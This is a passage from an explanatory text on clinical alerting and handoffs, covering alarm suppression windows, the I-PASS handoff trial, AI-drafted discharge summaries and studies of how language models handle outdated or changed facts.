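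With this window, the system warned of 90% of the failures, and a failure followed about 30% of the alarms. The published version of the study, Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2020), reports 0.05 alarms per patient per hour. In a full 60-bed unit like the one in Bern, that comes to three alarms an hour, about two of them false. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct, because the records could not show which patients had avoided a failure thanks to timely treatment.

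The length of the window determines how long a new problem can go unannounced. If a second problem starts at a random moment during the window, the average wait is half its length. That is 15 minutes in Bern and three hours with the Duke tool, which is a long time for a patient who has started to bleed. DIHI chose the longer window to leave time for new data to arrive. That makes sense when staff measure little between pages, since recalculating the risk from the same values adds no information.

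Suppose the tool pages a nurse at 1 a.m. about a patient's low oxygen. She gives him oxygen and he improves, but at 2 a.m. his blood pressure starts to fall. The software calculates a high risk again, but the six-hour window after the first page blocks another until 7 a.m. The window blocks all alerts about the patient, even when he has a new problem. If the software stored the main reason for each alert, it could silence only repeats with the same reason. It could also end the silence early when the risk rises well above its level at the first alert.

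Hyland and colleagues built in such a safeguard. If a patient's circulation fails and recovers during the 30 minutes, the system resets and can warn of another failure after 25 minutes. This covers a repeat failure, but the system predicts only circulatory failure, so any other problem needs its own alarm.

#### Withholding alarms in the first hour

A later warning system in Bern, called BEACON, predicts both circulatory and respiratory failure. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded its calculations for 212 patients over 114 days. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived in intensive care, and 16.5% of all logged alarms did come in the first hour. Patients who later developed organ failure set off these early alarms at almost the same rate as patients who remained stable (16.4 and 17.4 alarms per 100 patient-hours).

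The hospital now withholds first-hour alarms from doctors. This removes about one alarm in six, at a time when doctors are usually at the bedside anyway, so T in the interruption rule is close to zero. Doctors probably lose little information, because the early alarms did not distinguish the patients who would deteriorate.

Still, some patients deteriorate in that hour, perhaps after the admitting doctor has moved on to someone else. Noori and colleagues do not report how patients fared after the change. The software should keep calculating the risk during the hour and notify a physician at the end if it is still high. It should also log the alarms it withholds, so the hospital can check whether any came before a failure that staff missed.

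#### When silence comes from old data

The BEACON log also contained a more worrying kind of silence. Noori and colleagues looked at calculations made within eight hours before a circulatory failure, when the predicted risk should have been high. The average predicted risk was 0.18 if the patient's last lactate test (a blood test that helps detect poor circulation) was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old.

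The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients they are not worried about, so it treated an old test as a good sign. Some of the gap may reflect real differences, since patients with recent tests may have looked sicker. But all of these patients were about to deteriorate, so 0.01 was far too low. Hyland and colleagues found only a small effect when they checked for this during development, but they had excluded moments when the lactate value was missing.

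A score can therefore fall just because nobody has tested the patient lately. The software should keep the warning until a new measurement supports withdrawing it, as with an expired potassium warning.

BEACON's alarms may lead to fresher data. Staff ordered a lactate test within four hours after 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times for the same patients. Deterioration could have prompted both the alarms and the tests, so the alarms may not have caused the extra testing. If they did, silencing alarms would also reduce the testing that later alarms depend on.

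### Sending the alert to another team

Some staff are employed to be interrupted, such as a hospital's rapid response team, the critical care clinicians who go to patients deteriorating elsewhere in the hospital. In 2023, a committee at a New Jersey hospital group decided to send its most urgent AI alerts to this team instead of to the patient's main doctor or bedside nurse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15 drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*.

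The group uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score built into Epic's health record software. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. A score above 60 sends a notification to the rapid response team's mobile devices. The software withholds the notification if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

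Thomas Nahass, an intensive care physician, and his colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at the group's 11 hospitals before and after the system was introduced (Rutgers Health, *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*). Staff called the rapid response team in 37.5% of high-risk hospital stays after the introduction, up from 25.3% before, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

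The alerts probably did not cause the whole drop in deaths by themselves. Cutting the odds of death by 18% from a starting death rate of 23.1% means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. The response team saw patients in about 12 more stays per 100. If the benefit came only from those extra visits, more than one in four would have had to save a life, which seems too many. The team may also have reached other patients sooner. Nahass and colleagues credit staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and notifications to the team. Because the study compared two periods, other improvements in care could also have contributed.

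A randomized trial in 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, provides stronger evidence that early warnings can save lives. It tested a machine-learning system that uses nurses' notes and other entries. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients. The trial compared units with and without warnings, so it does not show who should receive them.

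Routing suits deterioration alerts because a response team can examine a patient without knowing why a doctor chose each of his drugs. It suits the apixaban dose less well. A night pharmacist can confirm that the dose should be halved based on the patient's creatinine, but if the patient also has a new clot, someone who knows the whole case should decide. The software should also transfer the message instead of copying it to both people, because alerts about abnormal scans at the Houston veterans' hospital fared worse when two doctors received them.

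Under the six-hour rule, an earlier sepsis alert blocks the notification even if nobody responded to that alert. Better routing would not fix this weakness. If the software instead started the six hours when a clinician recorded having seen the patient, an ignored alert could not block the next one.

### When people stop looking

A list or a status on a screen works only if people open it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week test in a busy emergency department of SHAKED, a decision support system that combines several large language models. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled answers clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

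Doctors also opened the system less as their shifts went on, with the odds falling 28% for each additional hour at work (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 17% six hours later. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, but the department may also have been busier later on, or doctors may have spent the end of their shifts finishing with patients they had already looked up. Ancker and colleagues measured how much clinicians worked in a year rather than how long they had been on duty that day, so the two findings don't conflict.

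In the interruption rule, T therefore grows during the shift. Suppose doctors are meant to read a list every four hours but open only half of the lists. A change that has just missed one list then waits eight hours on average, and the lowest value of p × H that justifies an interruption falls from 1.25 to about 0.63 minutes per hour. The kidney change has a value of 1, so it now justifies an interruption.

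Interrupting a tired doctor more often is a poor answer, though, because the doctor may respond no better to alerts than to the list. The software could instead record when each list is opened and pass items that have gone unread for too long to a pharmacist or another doctor. That keeps the estimate of T based on when people actually look at the list rather than when they are supposed to.

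## Handing the advice to the next person on duty

Software can instantly pass an alert to another doctor, but that doctor may not know why a colleague accepted the original advice. The same problem arises at every handoff, when one clinician or team transfers information and responsibility for a patient to another.

Suppose the apixaban patient's day doctor goes home at 8 p.m. She knows that he is only 3 kg over the weight limit for the lower dose and that a repeat creatinine is due overnight. The night doctor hears that he is 82, has atrial fibrillation, takes apixaban 5 mg and is stable. When a creatinine of 1.6 arrives at 3 a.m., it looks like a slightly worse kidney result in an old man, and the night doctor has no particular reason to connect it with the dose.

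Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, measured how much information was lost at hand-off in a simulated Friday evening at the University Hospitals of Geneva. Thirty physicians took over four patients, answered nurses' calls about two more, and then handed all six to a colleague. On average, they passed on 52% of what three senior doctors considered essential, and 63% of what they passed on was not on the senior doctors' list. Supervisors did no better than residents (doctors in training). Another panel might have drawn up a different list, but differences of opinion alone probably don't explain omissions on this scale.

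More than half of the handoffs (54%) included no plans for what might go wrong. Some of these omissions were harmless, because the senior doctors had listed no such plans for three of the eight cases. But in three of the cases where the doctors had listed plans, only 27% to 36% of the participants mentioned any.

### Triggers written for people

I-PASS, a method that many hospitals use to structure handoffs, takes its name from its five parts.

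| Part | What it covers | For the apixaban patient |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Stable |
| Patient summary | Why he is in hospital, what has happened and the plan | Atrial fibrillation; takes apixaban 5 mg because he meets only one criterion for the lower dose |
| Action list | What the next clinician has to do | Read the creatinine result due at about 3 a.m. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do if it does | If creatinine is 1.5 or more, halve the dose before 8 a.m. |
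| Synthesis by receiver | The next clinician repeats the main points | The night doctor repeats the limit and the deadline |

A contingency plan is a trigger written for a person, with a condition and a response. Software is better at watching for a laboratory value, because people get tired or busy with other patients. But a person can notice bleeding gums or new confusion that nobody has entered in the record. So the creatinine condition should go to both the software and the night doctor, while a plan for bleeding depends mainly on the people at the bedside.

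If the day doctor expects no problems, she should say so. Otherwise the night doctor can't tell whether she considered the question or forgot it.

The synthesis is a check that the message got through. All the Geneva participants asked questions when they took over their patients, but only one repeated the information back, and for only one patient. Huber and colleagues cite a study in which the most important point about a patient did not get across in 60% of cases, although the doctor handing over was convinced the colleague had understood it.

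### What the I-PASS trial found

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested I-PASS in nine pediatric training programs in the United States and Canada. Each site recorded errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then recorded errors again during the same six months of the following year. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback.

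Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning injuries caused by errors, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Once staff had finished their training, spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The trial had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. The nurses who searched the records for errors also knew whether I-PASS was in use, though the doctors who classified the errors did not. But the rate of unpreventable injuries stayed about the same, which makes a general change in the patients or the record-keeping less likely.

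Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites. The other three also improved their handoffs but had no significant fall in errors. One site's error rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that site the overall reduction would be about 17%.

The results are less encouraging for advice about drugs. Medication errors, which were about half of all errors before the trial, hardly changed (from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, a difference that could be due to chance), while all other errors together fell by 39%. Many medication errors are probably slips in calculating a dose or writing an order, which a better handoff would not prevent. The trial can't show how much the contingency plans contributed, because the sites introduced every part of the program together.

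The same group later took I-PASS to 32 hospitals, including community hospitals and ones that treat adults, and Medical Xpress (2022) reports a large reduction in adverse events there too. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked 705 written handoffs and found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months, but found no significant change in readmissions or complications. Many of these have causes other than a bad handoff.

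Local habits may explain some of the variation. *When teamwork is not enough* (Kim, 2026) analyzed staff surveys from 394 hospital units. Better teamwork was associated with better handoffs, and the link was somewhat stronger in units that regularly reviewed their own problems. The surveys recorded staff members' own ratings at one point in time, so they don't show that the reviews improved handoffs.

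### Do communication failures cause 80% of serious errors?

Many articles on handoffs begin with the claim that communication failures cause 80% of serious medical errors. An early version appears in a press release from the Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare (2010), an affiliate of the organization that accredits many US hospitals. The release estimates that 80% of serious errors "involve" miscommunication at handoffs, but gives no source or method.

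A few months later, the leader of the Center's handoff project said that the Joint Commission's database of serious events supported the figure. According to *Tackling hand-off communications* (2011), however, that database only lists communication breakdowns as one of the leading causes. The Joint Commission's *Transitions of Care* (2012) credited the estimate to "one study", a 2005 article by Solet and colleagues about how physicians communicate at handoffs.

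The claim also changed as people repeated it. Huber and colleagues write that poor handoffs are "responsible for" 80% of serious errors, which is much stronger than "involve". *Handoff Communication between Remote Healthcare Facilities* (Helmig, Cox and colleagues, 2020) applies the 80% to communication failures of every kind and to sentinel events, the most serious incidents that hospitals report.

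A Joint Commission presentation appeared to blame staff communication for nearly 70% of medical errors. When Clapper and Ching contacted its author for *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed to communication* (2020), she explained that the figure covered only errors already attributed to communication. They also reviewed 42 studies of medical errors and found that communication was the main cause in only four. But they counted some bad handoffs as failures of memory or judgment, so their review probably understates the problem.

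Better figures are much lower than 80%. Clapper and Ching cite an analysis of 23,658 malpractice cases in which about 30% involved a communication failure of some kind. *Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (2007) reports handoff problems in 20% of errors that involved trainees and 12% of those that did not. Handoffs are still worth improving at these rates, but even perfect handoffs would not prevent most errors.

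If these lower figures are right and handoffs play a part in only 12% to 20% of errors, better handoffs alone could hardly have cut errors by 23% in the I-PASS trial. Either handoff problems were more common at the trial's nine sites, or something else helped, such as the extra attention from senior doctors.

### Summaries written by AI

Hospitals have begun using language models to draft the summary of a patient's stay for the next doctor. Three recent evaluations compared these summaries with ones written by doctors or had doctors check them. None separately counted how often the summaries carried over pending results and changed plans, but the evaluations' other findings give reason for concern about both.

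Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, collected 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch academic hospital. In each pair, a doctor wrote one summary and GPT-4o wrote the other, which nobody edited. Clinicians who did not know which was which gave both kinds the same median total score. The AI summaries were shorter but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the AI summary in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's in 95.5%.

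Twenty of the AI summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and nine of those 20 lacked the management plan. The reviewers may have missed other omissions because they could not see the patients' full records. A summary that left out a pending culture, or gave Monday's plan instead of Wednesday's, could have looked correct to them. The model received laboratory results only if somebody had mentioned them in a note, so it could not report a pending test that the notes left out.

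In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), reviewers could compare GPT-4's summaries with the clinical notes. In the final test at a London hospital group, the section on plans and requested actions was complete in seven of nine cases and accurate in seven. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate. The researchers explain that doctors rarely record that they have finished a task, so the model had to guess which tasks were still open, and it often guessed wrong. It also had trouble when two specialties had written conflicting plans. Part of the difficulty arose because the researchers had removed dates and times to protect patients' privacy.

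A doctor is supposed to correct the AI draft. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 hospital stays in New York. Residents had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. They changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the summaries doctors had originally written.

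Senior doctors then rated the edited AI versions as more complete but more prone to false statements. They judged the doctor's version more accurate in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI version more accurate in 19, although most of the differences were slight. They attributed many of the AI's mistakes to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. The models could not read a whole record at once, so the software had worked from summaries of earlier summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. When a plan has changed, a summary that reverses the two decisions presents the canceled one as current.

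All three studies used models that are now well out of date. Newer models can read much longer records, which should reduce errors in the order of events. But a better model can't detect that a doctor completed a task if nobody recorded it. Hospitals can avoid some of this guesswork by copying pending tests and contingency plans from the stored record of the advice, and using the model only to write the account of the stay.

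### Old text under a new date

Doctors often begin a daily note by copying the previous day's. Small and colleagues mention unedited copied passages among the habits that make notes worse. At their hospitals, clinicians keep a running summary that automatically fills in the discharge summary and are expected to correct it before the patient leaves.

Copying can make old advice look current. Suppose Monday's note lists the apixaban patient's creatinine as 1.2 and 5 mg as the right dose. If doctors copy this into Tuesday's and Wednesday's notes, it appears under Wednesday's date although the blood was drawn on Monday. A language model summarizing the notes may then treat the two copies as confirmations, even though nobody has checked anything since Monday.

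Small and colleagues report that the software now links each fact in a draft to a clinical note. This helps a doctor catch invented facts, but a link to Wednesday's note would seem to support the wrong date. The link should go to the laboratory result, with the time of the blood sample. If the software can't trace a value to a measurement, it should show the date as unknown instead of using the date of the note. It can also compare each note with the previous one and mark unchanged sentences.

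Copied task lists need the same treatment. An instruction to check a blood culture can stay in the notes for days after someone has read the result, and the next doctor has to find out whether it still applies.

### A better handoff line

The apixaban patient's written handoff might contain this line:

> AF, on apixaban 5 mg twice daily, stable. Bloods pending.

The night doctor can't tell from this which blood test is pending or why it matters. A more useful version would be:

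> The dosing program advised apixaban 5 mg twice daily, based on the patient's creatinine of 1.2 (blood drawn today at 06:00) and his weight of 63 kg. A repeat creatinine is due at about 03:00. If it is 1.5 or more, the dose should be changed to 2.5 mg before the 08:00 dose. If he bleeds, the doctor responsible should decide within the hour whether to stop the drug. Dr. Osei is responsible until 08:00, then Dr. Hale. The advice lapses tomorrow at 20:00 unless someone confirms it, but he should stay on the drug while it is being reviewed.

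This version includes the age of the facts, a named owner and a time when the advice expires, none of which the five parts of I-PASS explicitly require. It also includes a fallback, so that nobody stops an anticoagulant just because the advice has expired.

The new line is about seven times as long as the old one and would take roughly half a minute to read aloud. With about 2.5 minutes per patient, a doctor could read out one or two recommendations this way, but not ten. Software can fill in the written version from the stored record, so the doctors can discuss only the advice that might change before the next handoff.

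The night doctor should also confirm the condition and the deadline, since a click on "received" shows only that the message arrived. Written confirmation can work. Helmig and colleagues tested an email handoff between a children's cancer hospital and two distant clinics, in which the receiver had to reply to confirm the plan. Staff completed the exchange for 10 of 12 patient transfers, and each message took about 5 to 10 minutes to write and read. That is reasonable when a child is moving between cities, but too long to spend on every patient at every shift change.

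### Reassessing at every handoff

A handoff is a good time to reassess advice. The doctor who knows the reasons for it is still there to answer questions, and both doctors are already thinking about the patient, so raising a small change is much less disruptive than interrupting someone later. A colleague with no stake in the original decision may also question it.

The difficulty is the number of handoffs. The Joint Commission's *Take 5* estimates that a typical teaching hospital may have more than 4,000 a day. If each involved one live recommendation and a five-minute reassessment, the work would take

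4,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 hours a day,

or about 42 eight-hour shifts. Most of that time would go on confirming advice that had not changed.

If software instead reran every recommendation shortly before the handoff, staff would need to discuss only those that had changed, passed their time limit or lost part of their basis. If those were 5% of the total, staff would discuss 200 a day, which would take about 17 hours of work. The I-PASS trial does not show whether this extra work is worthwhile, because it tested better communication and did not require anyone to reassess advice.

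The day team should do most of the reassessing. Huber and colleagues note that a night doctor covers more patients, has met few of them and has less supervision. If a recommendation will expire at 2 a.m., the day doctor should review it before leaving, so that the night doctor has to deal only with new events. The handoff should not restart the time limit, because the advice is still based on blood drawn at 6 a.m.

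## Getting the AI to revise its own advice

When the apixaban patient's creatinine rises to 1.6, a program with a fixed dosing rule only has to rerun the rule to get the right dose. A language model is less predictable. Its input may contain the old creatinine, the new one and its own earlier advice, and its next answer can be based on any of them. A trigger therefore helps only if the model uses the new fact.

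### Noticing a change without acting on it

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented scenarios about everyday life. In one, a user mentions that he cycles to work every day, and months later that he broke his leg playing basketball. The later message doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it implies that he can't cycle for now. The researchers hid both conversations among unrelated ones, in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). They gave each model three queries per scenario, 1,200 in all. In the cycling scenario, one query asked directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumed he did by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike he rides every day. The last simply asked for a commuting plan for the week.

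The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the two kinds of scenario in the test.

| System | Direct question | Outdated premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

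Gemini usually identified outdated facts when asked about them, but it accepted an outdated premise in more than three quarters of cases. Clinicians' questions often contain such premises. If a nurse asks when the patient's next 5 mg of apixaban is due after the dose has changed, a model that answers only "8 a.m." implies that 5 mg is still correct.

Half of the scenarios change the fact itself, as when a user moves from Seattle to Portland. The other half change something the fact depends on, like the broken leg, and these were harder. Gemini's score on ordinary requests fell from 71% to 55%. Newer models have replaced these and would probably score higher, but a hospital should still test whether a model acts on a change, not just whether it can report one.

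Chao and colleagues also looked for where LightMem, an add-on that stores and retrieves memories for a model, failed. For ordinary requests, LightMem retrieved the new fact in 67.8% of cases, but the model still answered wrongly in 78.6% of those cases. When a new fact arrived, LightMem usually found the related old memory but marked it for updating only 3.3% of the time. Otherwise, both the old memory and the new fact stayed in the store.

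When a new fact arrives, CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, keeps, replaces or retires each affected memory, or marks the current state as unknown. It also searches related topics, so if the user moves, it checks their commute too. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But the model still handled only 37.5% of ordinary requests correctly, so removing an old fact does not ensure that a model infers what the new one implies.

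### Checking old memories before using them

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the check later, when an AI agent returns to a task that others have continued without it. The system saves a snapshot of the agent's working memory when the agent leaves. When the agent returns, a language model scans the events it missed for any that might undermine an old memory, and a second step examines each suspected pair. Its purpose is similar to that of a truth maintenance system, but nobody has recorded the links in advance, so the model has to infer them.

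The agent must also be allowed to see each surviving memory, and the memory must still be in force, apply to the present task and have a traceable source. TRACE then checks whether the memories together cover everything the agent needs for its open tasks. If they don't, the agent either waits or starts with an empty memory.

In one test case, a user said they were always asleep by 10:30 p.m. Later the user took an evening shift at a bookstore and started getting home around 12:30 or 1 a.m. The landlord then offered a $100 rent reduction for locking the courtyard gate at exactly 10:15 every night. Without TRACE, the model recognized that the bedtime had changed, but its advice about the gate addressed only the safety of going outside after dark. With TRACE, it advised against signing because locking the gate would probably conflict with the shift.

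On 200 of the harder STALE scenarios, TRACE had higher overall accuracy than the best comparison method, with 52.3% against 30.0% for a Qwen model, 88.8% against 70.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 54.4% against 26.9% for a DeepSeek model. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because here the models read selected memories instead of the whole history.

The extra accuracy required more computation. In a comparison on 60 scenarios, TRACE scored 58.9% and used about 500,000 tokens per scenario, while simpler methods used about 217,000. CUPMem scored 80.6% but used almost two million.

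TRACE also failed in some cases. One user had preferred familiar places but later described exploring new neighborhoods without a plan. TRACE did not detect this change, and the model kept basing its advice on the old preference. Another user had switched to borrowing whichever tablet was available and asked about a $150 software license tied to a single machine. TRACE correctly retired the old memory, but the model declined to make a recommendation, even though it had the facts it needed.

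Accuracy fell from 73.3% when the agent left early in the history to 43.3% when it left later. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop to longer absences, but an agent that leaves later is away for less time. A more likely cause is that it has more old memories to check. Chance may also have contributed, since each group had only 20 scenarios.

TRACE brought no consistent benefit on a test in which new information openly replaced the old, because simple overwriting works well there. On a similar test in *TEPA* (2026), a system that replaced each old fact in its memory with the latest one answered 89% of questions correctly, compared with 63% for a version that never revoked anything. A new creatinine result openly replaces the last one, so ordinary software can handle it. Hospitals need the expensive check mainly for facts in free text, such as a note that a patient's daughter, who used to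 organize his tablets, has moved away.

### Labels that state when something stopped applying

*Stale-Document Poisoning* tests whether models can work out from dates alone that a document is too old to use. It uses 50 pieces of advice that official sources later reversed. Each model saw the same old document twice, once with a question dated before the reversal and once with a question dated after it. In a second version, the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying.

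The table shows how much less often a model gave the old answer once the advice had expired. A score of 1 means the model always switched correctly, and 0 means the date made no difference.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

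With dates alone, the larger models made the required switch in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. This is partly unsurprising because a publication date doesn't show when advice was reversed, and a model that had never learned of the reversal couldn't infer it. With an end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The result is therefore less impressive as reasoning, but it is more useful in practice because a hospital can supply the end date.

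Each entry that a model reads should therefore carry its period of validity and, if something has replaced it, a link to the replacement.

| Entry | Typical label | Better label |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic guideline | March 2024 version | In force from March 4, 2024 to March 1, 2026; replaced by the March 2026 version |
| Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL | Monday | Blood drawn Monday 06:00; replaced by 1.6, drawn Tuesday 03:00 |
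| Apixaban 5 mg twice a day | Advised Monday | Withdrawn Tuesday 03:20 because creatinine reached 1.6 |
| Penicillin allergy | 2009 | Swollen face and trouble breathing in 2009; no end date; remove only after specialist review |

Nobody knows a guideline's end date when it is published, so someone has to add it later. Copies that an AI system saved before then won't include it. It is safer for the system to save the guideline's identifier and look up its status whenever it uses the advice. The date of the next scheduled review can't replace this check, because a guideline can remain sound after that date or be reversed before it.

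Wrong labels can do harm too. In the same study, ranking recent documents higher in search results lowered the rate of errors from old documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but incorrect dates could push an outdated document to the top. A hospital also can't simply have a model write the labels. One Llama model labeled every outdated medical document as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones.

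Even a correct label may not be enough if the old version stays next to the new one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two ways of storing facts. Both put the same current statement first for every question, but one also left older versions further down the list. When the statements showed no dates, the older versions lowered the accuracy of the two models that read the lists by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points.

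Doctors need old creatinine values to see a trend, so instead of deleting them, the software could give the model one current value and a separate, clearly marked history. The software also has to recognize when two entries concern the same thing. In Murshed's test, a method that matched full names found the current fact 97.2% of the time, but only 16.9% once later statements used shortened names. A record that contains "creatinine", "Cr" and "renal function" could cause the same problem, which is a good reason to match laboratory values by code.

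### When medical knowledge changes

Medicine has reversed some confident advice. Doctors tightly controlled the blood sugar of critically ill patients because early evidence favored it, until the NICE-SUGAR study found that this increased deaths. Experts also withdrew or narrowed standard recommendations for routine beta-blockers after a heart attack that left the heart pumping normally, and for vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures.

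*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that guidelines often need reassessment within a few years. Guidelines change more slowly than a potassium level, so few three-month prescriptions will outlast the guideline behind them. But a guideline change simultaneously affects every patient treated under it. When a new version comes out, a hospital should therefore search for all live recommendations based on the old one.

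Wu and colleagues built a test called DriftMedQA to measure how models handle outdated advice. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines, wrote an "outdated" counterpart to each, and generated 4,290 patient scenarios. The seven models they tested included GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B, and Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. The small Ministral-8B rejected the most outdated advice, 80%.

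This may reflect a tendency to agree more than a memory of old standards. A model that approved everything would score 100% on current advice and 0% on outdated advice, and Qwen2.5-72B came close to this. The researchers also invented the outdated versions, so many of them were never real guidance that a model could have learned. Either way, asking a model whether last year's advice is still correct is a weak check for a hospital. Asking it what it would advise now, without showing it the old advice, should work better.

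Models also have trouble with real reversals. *Stale-Document Poisoning* reports that 12 models answered 61% to 90% of questions about recent medical reversals correctly, compared with 88% to 100% for long-settled ones, although the recent questions may also have been harder. Giving six open models the current document almost eliminated the errors, with at least 86 of 87 answers correct.

An outdated document made small Llama and Qwen models abandon 30% and 37% of the medical answers they had got right unaided. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers. Hospitals have good reason to tell a model to follow local guidelines, but that instruction makes an outdated copy more dangerous.

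Wu and colleagues found that document lookup made models endorse current advice more often, but two small models became worse at rejecting outdated advice. Combining lookup with training on pairs of current and outdated recommendations gave the best overall scores.

### How far a new finding should move a judgment

Medical schools have long used script concordance tests to examine how people revise a judgment. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds one finding. The test taker rates how much the finding strengthens or weakens the case for that option, and the score depends on agreement with a panel of experts.

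PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues that gave 750 such questions to ten language models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, o1-preview at 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview at 52.1%. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 58.8%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

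The models chose extreme answers too often, and they changed their judgment when a finding should have made no difference. Models trained to reason step by step were especially prone to extreme answers. In a hospital, such a model might reverse sound advice because of an irrelevant result.

These scores should be read with some caution because doctors disagree too. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on similar questions, drawn from 194 real emergency cases, in which the evidence arrives in stages. The models were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. Two emergency physicians gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time, so a model that differs from an expert by one step on the scale hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

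### Starting afresh or updating the old answer

A system can reassess a case by reading the current facts as if for the first time or by adjusting its earlier answer. Adjusting can anchor the new answer too closely to the earlier one, though it sounds more efficient.

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, compared the two methods on the records of 2,000 intensive care patients. Several times during a patient's first day, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. For the main model, Qwen3-8B, seeing its own previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46.2% of cases and more accurate in 30.3%. Its average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. All eight models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and MedGemma families, had larger average errors when updating, though some increases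 were as small as 0.4 points.

Zeng and Zhang then kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the previous estimate shown to the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points on average, about a third of the 80-point increase. If the same share carried over each time, an error of 40 points would shrink to about 13 after one update and 4 after two. The effect of an occasional bad estimate would mostly disappear within two updates, but that could take days if the model reassessed a case only twice a week.

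The model also responded more to signs of worsening breathing, which raised its estimate by 45 points when strong, than to equally strong signs of improvement, which lowered it by 26. Part of the difference arose because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, but adjusting for this did not remove all of it. A system like that would tend to leave warnings in place after patients had recovered, which would add to alert fatigue.

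Telling the model to consider the current evidence first made its estimates no more accurate. Warning it that the previous estimate might be wrong or outdated slightly increased the average error. A stricter method worked better: it accepted an update only if the patient's oxygen levels, breathing rate and similar measurements had clearly moved in the same direction, and otherwise used a fresh estimate. But it accepted only 5.6% of the updates, and was still no more accurate on average than using a fresh estimate every time.

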